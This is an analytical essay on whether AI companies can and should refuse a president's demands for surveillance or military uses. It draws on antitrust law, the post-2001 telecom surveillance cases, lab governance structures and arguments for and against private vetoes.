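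Labs have several legal options short of agreeing with each other to refuse. Each can publish its own limits and decide alone to keep them, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. OpenAI and Google already say they share Anthropic's two red lines, at least in general terms. Competitors may also lobby Congress together for a law that bans a practice. But if executives privately promise each other that they will refuse, a court could treat those promises as an illegal agreement.

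The Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law, and both are now under the president's influence. The government can also sue as an injured customer and recover three times its losses. Even a weak case would give an administration a reason to demand the labs' emails and question their executives under oath.

The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a "voluntary agreement" for national defense. But the government has to approve the agreement first, so the Act would protect labs that jointly helped the president but not labs that jointly refused him. Congress could pass an exemption for joint refusals, but the president could veto it.

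## Whether companies hold firm: the record and the incentives

Antitrust law makes it risky for labs to promise each other to refuse a president, so each lab's leaders have to decide alone. When earlier presidents wanted help from private companies, most gave it. A few refused, and some of those later gave in on a different matter.

### The telephone companies after 2001

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications and to collect phone records in bulk, without going to the surveillance court. The NSA needed the telephone companies' help, and instead of court orders it gave them letters saying that the president had authorized the program. According to a 2007 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, all but one of the letters also said that the attorney general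 had found the program lawful. The remaining letter said that the White House counsel, the president's lawyer, had found it lawful.

A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden later leaked, estimated that three companies gave the agency access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. The NSA could therefore manage without the other companies' help.

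Customers sued after newspapers revealed the program in 2005 and 2006. The Stored Communications Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each customer who wins such a case, so a company that had unlawfully disclosed the records of 10 million people could in theory have owed $10 billion.

Congress removed that risk in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) calls the immunity for telephone companies a particularly contentious part of the law. The law required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a court order or certain other official demands (Willamette Law Online, 2011). A company also qualified for immunity if it had been assured in writing that the president had authorized the program and that the program was lawful, even if that assurance was wrong.

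The government then asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss all the customers' claims against the companies on this ground alone, according to his *Order*. He dismissed them in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011).

The companies could not have known in 2001 that Congress would later give them immunity, so the immunity doesn't explain why they helped. But because of it, an AI lab's lawyers could now reasonably advise that a company with a letter from the White House is safer helping than refusing.

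### Qwest

Qwest, a Denver telephone company, refused to give the NSA its customers' phone records. JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006) reports that Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, learned that the NSA had no warrant and concluded that handing over the records would violate federal telecommunications law. JURIST contrasts Qwest with AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth, though Verizon and BellSouth disputed reports that they had given the NSA such records.

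Nacchio later said that the government punished Qwest. A jury had convicted him in April 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading, for selling shares when he allegedly knew that the company would miss its targets. He countered that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*, he alleged in his appeal papers that the government withdrew a $200 million contract after Qwest refused to join an NSA program that the company's top lawyer considered illegal. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) adds that he dated the refusal to a meeting on February 27, 2001, and said that other agencies had denied Qwest contracts too.

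Nobody has proved Nacchio's claim, and he had a strong motive to make it. The meeting took place more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and officials redacted the details of the program, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA was asking for the same records it wanted later that year. The trial judge kept the argument from the jury, according to Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction*. Unsealed court documents contradicted the claim, according to Law360's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*. Even if Qwest lost the contract, the agency may have had another reason.

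There is better evidence that Nacchio refused than that he was punished for it. He was turning down a request, and he could cite the lack of a warrant. An AI lab would face a harder decision if the president's lawyers had told it that no warrant was necessary, as they do with purchased location data.

### Apple and ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report where they had seen ICE officers. On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi said her office had demanded that Apple remove it from the App Store. Apple removed it the same day. Fortune (2025) reports that Apple told the developer, Joshua Aaron, that information from law enforcement showed the app broke Apple's rules.

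Bondi said the app endangered officers. Apple may have believed her, since a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the week before and officials said he had used apps that track agents. But no judge had examined the evidence or ordered Apple to do anything. Google removed a similar app and said the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025).

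Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December, arguing that they had unlawfully coerced Apple. Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025) notes that he did not sue Apple. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf in March, quotes Bondi taking credit for the removal.

Tim Cook ran Apple both when it fought the FBI over the San Bernardino phone in 2016 and when it removed ICEBlock. In the FBI case, Apple was defending a security feature it sold to every iPhone owner, while ICEBlock was another developer's free app, and Apple lost almost nothing by removing it. The different choices suggest that a company's willingness to refuse depends heavily on whether the demand threatens its own business.

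### Promises that companies changed

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to help analyze drone footage, is the best-known case of staff reversing a company's decision. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and then pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

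Google gave up little money by leaving Maven. According to The New York Times, an executive told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, in a year when Google's parent company took in more than $130 billion. Other companies continued the work. By 2026 the Pentagon was using Maven, with Claude running inside it, in a war with Iran.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI lab, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fourteen months later Google agreed to supply AI for classified work.

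OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It kept its rules against developing weapons and harming people, and said the change would allow projects such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. That purpose is reasonable, and a total ban would have ruled it out. But after the change, OpenAI had to decide which military work to accept instead of declining all of it.

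Anthropic also dropped a major pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Under a new version of its safety policy, effective February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the same day.

The pledge concerned how Anthropic develops AI, and the Pentagon dispute concerned what a customer may do with it, so Anthropic could change the pledge without giving up its position in the dispute. Two days after the change, it refused Hegseth. But Anthropic changed the pledge on the reasoning that a pause achieves little when rivals keep building, and by the same reasoning a refusal may achieve little if rivals keep selling to the government. Anthropic accepted that reasoning for its own development but did not apply it to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

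In November 2026 Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's investor filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

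### Anthropic's founders, trust and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors therefore have a good answer to a shareholder who complains that refusing the government cost money. The duty protects the public much less, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, and courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no conflict of interest.

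Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 19, 2026. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

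If Amodei decided to let an administration use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the trust could not cancel the contract. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop him, they would have to win over the four directors they had elected or replace them with people who would act.

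The trustees and directors would also need to know about the surveillance. If the work was classified, those without the right clearance might learn only that the company had a government contract.

The same structure could work against a chief executive who wanted to refuse. Trustees who feared a long fight would destroy the company could elect directors who preferred to settle. The founders could not outvote the trust on those four seats in an ordinary election, but thezvi believes the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees other than the founders hold their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

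Much therefore depends on the founders, and the arrangement won't last forever. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, a common defense against takeovers. Staggered terms would also slow an administration's allies if they bought shares to change the company's policy.

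### OpenAI's foundation and the 2023 firing

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the foundation holding about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. A safety committee at the foundation can stop the release of a model. If Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed to help a president misuse AI, the foundation could replace the directors who supported him, and the new directors could dismiss him.

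But mostly the same people sat on the boards of the business and the foundation when OpenAI adopted this structure. If they had approved a government contract for the business, they would be unlikely to overrule that decision on the foundation's board.

OpenAI's nonprofit board has fired a chief executive once, when it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

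A board that tried to stop a chief executive from giving in to a president would probably face a similar test. It would have a better chance than the 2023 board if it could tell employees exactly what the government wanted, but a gag order or classified contract could prevent that.

### Investors and customers

Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the price set for its public offering. thezvi writes that both receive shares without voting rights. They have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

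Anthropic has the cash to resist for a while. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the offering, against about $70 billion in commitments due within 12 months. But its later payments depend on continued growth, which gives its leaders a reason to avoid a long dispute that frightens customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns investors the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

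Some customers reward refusal. Within two days of Trump's order against Anthropic, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Consumers could support the company at no risk, but the business customers who contacted Anthropic with worries had their own government contracts to protect, and businesses bring in much more of Anthropic's revenue than consumers do.

### Staff letters and court briefs in 2026

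In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal the same week. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation.

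More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the San Francisco case. They signed as individuals. Microsoft took a larger risk by filing a brief in its own name while selling software to the Pentagon.

Google agreed to a contract in April despite a protest signed by about 560 employees. They were about 0.3 percent of its workforce, compared with nearly 5 percent who signed in 2018. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

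Employees may still affect the terms. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days, after criticism from inside and outside the company. Senior researchers have disproportionate influence for such a small group, because a rival would hire them immediately. They lose much of that influence if every rival has signed the same kind of contract.

Employees can also reveal that a company has secretly helped the government. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, provided some of the best public evidence about the post-2001 surveillance when he described a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA.

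### Refusals and compliance that nobody sees

A history of famous cases can make companies look more willing to refuse government demands than they are, because companies have reasons to publicize a refusal but often have a duty to keep quiet when they help. Apple publicized its refusal in 2016, but not the dozens of earlier cases in which it had extracted data from phones for investigators.

Suppose companies receive 100 improper demands, refuse 20 and comply with 80. If half of the refusals become public but only 5 percent of the cases of compliance do, people will hear of 10 refusals and 4 cases of compliance. Companies will seem to refuse 71 percent of improper demands when they actually refuse 20 percent.

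The public record can also understate how often companies refuse. A company may turn down an official in a private meeting, and neither side may want to talk about it. If only one of the 20 refusals became public, along with eight cases of compliance, companies would seem to refuse just 11 percent of the time. Qwest's refusal stayed secret for more than four years, and Yahoo's for more than five. Anthropic's refusal of surveillance work for law enforcement contractors became public in 2025 only because officials complained to a reporter.

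Nobody knows which error is larger. Official counts of demands don't settle the question because they don't separate proper demands from improper ones. The known cases are better evidence of why companies refuse than of how often they do.

### Court orders and emergencies

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is poor evidence of what it would do under a court order, because it could decline a contract without breaking any law. Microsoft, Yahoo and Lavabit all resisted at first, but none was still withholding what a judge had demanded after the appeals and fines ended.

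Anthropic disputed the June 2026 export order on Fable but obeyed it without waiting for a court to rule. The comparison with a demand to assist misuse is imperfect, because this order required the company to stop providing a model.

An emergency might weaken a company's resolve even without an order. Officials would say that lives depended on quick help, and sometimes they would be right. Executives would have little time to check a legal claim, and critics would blame them for any attack that followed a refusal. Anthropic kept its two limits after the war with Iran began, which is some evidence of firmness. But it also let the military keep using Claude, so it never had to choose between keeping its limits and supporting the war.

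The telephone companies began helping the NSA within weeks of September 11, and part of the surveillance program was still running without court approval more than five years later. An AI lab could prepare for a similar emergency by deciding in advance to demand a written legal basis for any help it gives and to stop after a fixed period unless a court approves it.

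## Whether companies should have this power

If a lab decides in advance when it will refuse a president, its unelected executives are preparing to resist an elected official. Critics of Anthropic's refusal think this is wrong even if the executives mean well. Defenders of the refusal mostly answer that declining a sale is not the same as governing. That argument works well while the government has other suppliers, but is weaker without them.

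### The objection

The case against company refusal rests on three premises:

1. How the government uses force and surveillance is a public decision.
2. Elected officials answer to voters for that decision, and chief executives don't.
3. A company that limits lawful uses of its model makes part of the decision itself.

If all three are true, a private company has made a decision that belongs to the public. Trump made this objection on February 27, when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", as TechNet quotes him.

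The America First Policy Institute makes the argument in more detail. Thayer said after Judge Lin's ruling that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to companies seeking profit. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that gains from being inside military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". O’Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, adds in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company can't market itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

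The Pentagon also worried about limits that Anthropic had not yet set. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander can plan around two known limits but not around new ones that a supplier might add next year.

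Some technology writers who supported Anthropic also saw merit in the government's position. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel joined the *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In it, they asked the court to rule for Anthropic in a way that "preserves lawful Pentagon power". They accepted that the Pentagon may exclude a risky supplier, as long as officials first make the findings Congress required.

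### What Anthropic's defenders reply

Buyers and sellers may normally decline terms they dislike. Anthropic opened its appeal brief by accepting that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative legal group, quotes a brief whose signers argue that a private company may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may refuse those products.

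Thayer agrees that a company may stay out of military work altogether, so the disagreement is about companies that sell to the military with conditions. Anthropic has a good answer to him, because the Pentagon knew about the two limits when it built Claude into its systems. A lab could not give that answer about a limit it added after the military had come to depend on its model.

Refusal also leaves the government free to get what it wants in another way, as the Pentagon did by turning to other labs. If no company would sell, Congress could require one to by law, within constitutional limits. On this view, the Pentagon still decided how to fight and whom to watch, because Anthropic's decision covered only its own product.

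Defenders add that winning an election does not authorize a president to break the law. The 149 former judges who supported Anthropic argued that courts' ordinary power of review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. These arguments do not fully answer Thayer or O'Neill, who object only to limits on lawful uses. But an administration's own officials are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and voters often don't hear about the decision.

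The ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives an example from the Pentagon. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data from smartphones in the United States for at least two and a half years, and its analysts needed approval only from other agency officials to search it. The military's Special Operations Command bought a tool that let users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and trace where else one of them had been. Some of the data the military bought came from a Muslim prayer app.

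The two groups call the Pentagon's promise to use AI only lawfully "cold comfort", because the government considered these purchases lawful. The example also weakens the claim that officials answer to voters for such decisions. Voters can't punish officials for a choice that an agency approves internally and doesn't announce, and a second-term president can't run again.

The last reply is that the Constitution has always relied partly on unelected private bodies to restrain the government. In 1971 The New York Times and The Washington Post published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, over the Nixon administration's objections, and the Supreme Court refused to stop them.

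The comparison with newspapers works well when a lab exposes a misuse or sues over it, but less well when a lab withholds a model, because a newspaper changes what voters know without taking away the government's ability to act. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to design a model. If this is right, a lab that trains its model to refuse a task is partly like an editor who declines to print an article. But unlike an article, a model can also do work for the government, such as sorting phone records.

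A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists defended Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance on different grounds, which do not depend on restraining anyone. They argued that such surveillance treats people as objects and sources of data, and that the company took a principled stance by refusing, according to Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company’s suit against government*. Similarly, a doctor may refuse to take part in executions because she does not want to help kill someone, even if the state will find another doctor. The objection about private vetoes has little force against this kind of refusal, but much more against a company that refuses in order to stop a president.

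### Refusing and being punished for it

Someone could think Anthropic was wrong to keep its limits and still think the government was wrong to punish it. Many of the briefs on Anthropic's side concern only the punishment. TechNet and the other trade groups warned that technology companies will reconsider whether to sell to the government if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a national security finding. In its October request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

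Seventeen former national security officials who served presidents of both parties supported the request. They wrote that the ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that fell out of favor, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Foretek (2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and others argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

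These are good reasons for the government to respond only by buying from someone else. They don't show that companies should have the power to stop a president. The trade groups in particular would want predictable contracts just as much if Anthropic's two limits were foolish.

### When there is nowhere else to buy

O'Neill's point about indispensable companies is the most serious problem for Anthropic's defenders. They can't claim both that one company's refusal would stop a president and that he could still get the same capability elsewhere. Refusal works only if there is no substitute for the company, and the lack of a substitute also makes the refusal look like a veto.

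Suppose five labs make models that can find serious flaws in an enemy's computer systems, and one refuses to sell its model for attacks. The government buys from another, so the lab has only chosen its customers. If only one lab has such a model, its chief executive may decide whether the attack happens. Even if the contract and the reasons for refusing are the same, the executive then has a power that the Constitution gives to elected officials.

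Congress could pass a law to overrule an executive who refuses a government demand, but that might take months. The Pentagon might not be able to wait that long during a war, and in 2026 Congress could not agree to renew Section 702 before it expired. The argument that the government can always legislate is therefore weakest in an emergency, when a supplier would have the most power.

In November, a Trump-aligned think tank sided against Anthropic and urged the appeals court not to rehear the case. It cited the company's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026). If a technology is that dangerous, there is a strong argument for public control over it. But the danger is also a reason not to give one president unlimited use of it, and public control could include rules from Congress as well as orders from the Pentagon.

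A refusal is easier to defend if someone with public authority can reverse it. If a lab withholds a model until a judge or Congress has considered the matter, it delays the president but doesn't have the final word. If one lab became irreplaceable, Congress could go further and treat it like a telephone company, with a legal duty to serve the government except in cases specified by law. That would answer the complaint about unelected executives, but it would also take away most of the lab's freedom to refuse.

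### Four refusals

An argument for or against company refusal in general has to cover very different situations. Four of them test where the limits should be.

Suppose a White House aide asks an AI lab to break the law by helping him get into the email of the president's election opponent without a warrant. Nobody in the debate over Anthropic argues that a lab has a duty to help with this. But the aide will probably bring a letter from a government lawyer saying that the request is legal. The risks favor refusing until a court has ruled, because a judge can order the lab to help if its refusal was wrong, but can't undo the harm once the aide has read the email. In a real emergency, though, even a short delay might lead to deaths.

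A government request can be lawful but abusive. For example, an agency might want to use purchased phone records to list protest organizers, which no court has prohibited. Thayer's objection is strong here, because the lab would be substituting its own judgment for the law. But Congress has not clearly approved the practice either. A lab should be able to decline work that elected legislators have left unsettled, provided it isn't inventing a rule because it dislikes this customer.

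An AI lab may appeal a lawful, court-approved order, such as a warrant for a murder suspect's conversations with a chatbot. If it loses and still refuses to comply, it is claiming a right to overrule the courts, and the next company to claim that right might use it to hide its own crimes. Courts make mistakes, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did when it approved the bulk collection of phone records. Even then, a company can keep appealing and ask the court to publish its reasoning, and executives who can't accept the result can resign.

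A lab might support the work of several agencies under one president, then withdraw from the same work because the other party won. This is the worst of the four refusals, because the executives are trying to undo part of an election. It might still be legal, because if the design of a model is protected speech, the protection does not depend on the speaker's motives. Officials have already suspected Anthropic of political bias, so a lab needs some way to show that it would have given the same answer to a president its leaders voted for.

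The table applies three possible principles to these situations.

| Situation | Refuse only what is illegal | Refuse only what published rules forbid every customer | Refuse anything until a court orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful order | Refuse | Refuse, if the rules cover it | Refuse |
| Lawful but abusive request | Help | Refuse, if the rules cover it | Refuse |
| Lawful order that a court has approved | Help | Refuse, if the rules cover it | Help |
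| President of the wrong party | Help | Help | Refuse |

Each principle fails in some cases if a company uses it alone. A company that judged demands only by legality would have to help with the list of protest organizers. If it followed only its published rules, it could end up defying a final court order. If it relied only on court review, it could refuse to sell to a president because of his party, since no judge would normally order the sale.

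Combining these approaches works better. A company could refuse demands that are illegal or that its published rules forbid for all customers, but comply if it loses in court. It would refuse to help with the break-in or the list, comply with the warrant, and treat presidents of both parties the same way.

The labs don't yet meet this standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to their public rules for some government customers. A lab could publish its criteria for exceptions, such as how much independent oversight an agency faces, and apply them no matter who is president. To address Swingle's worry about new red lines, it could promise to apply new limits only to new contracts. Published rules would make a private company's decisions more predictable and harder to bend for political reasons, but they wouldn't give voters a say in those decisions.

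### Companies that help willingly or want power themselves

People who debate vetoes assume that a company and a president disagree. If the two agree, the company may never object, and the public may never find out.

Four human rights and technology groups raised a version of this problem in Lin's court, in a brief supporting neither side. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) explains their argument that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems, which the company allows. The Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers worked on the brief, said that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may "define for themselves" what counts as safe or lawful AI-assisted targeting. It also alleged that the military had used Claude in war crimes, though no court appears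 to have found that it did.

Their argument usefully corrects both sides. A company that refuses two uses has agreed to all the others, and its reputation for refusing may make people less likely to examine what it permits. A usage policy also can't restrain a company that wants to help the government, because the company can rewrite it, as Google did with its pledge on weapons and surveillance.

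Personal ties between a president and a lab's owner increase the danger. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort for several months. Their later quarrel suggests such an alliance may not last, and there is no public evidence that xAI has helped Trump misuse AI. But an owner who shares a president's aims could offer him a model with no limits without asking for anything in return.

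A company that can refuse government demands could also use that power for its own benefit. Suppose the only lab with a vital model tells the White House that it will withhold the next version unless the Justice Department drops an antitrust case. The lab could claim to be withholding the model for ethical reasons, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. A lab's leaders might even try to seize power themselves, as the Forethought report on coups warns.

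The main protections against an overly powerful company are outside inspection, laws that bind every lab, and competing suppliers. However, competition also makes any one lab's refusal less effective. Amodei has called for regulation of all US frontier AI companies, according to CNA. Inspection and regulation could also expose a company secretly helping a president, if the inspectors did not answer to him.
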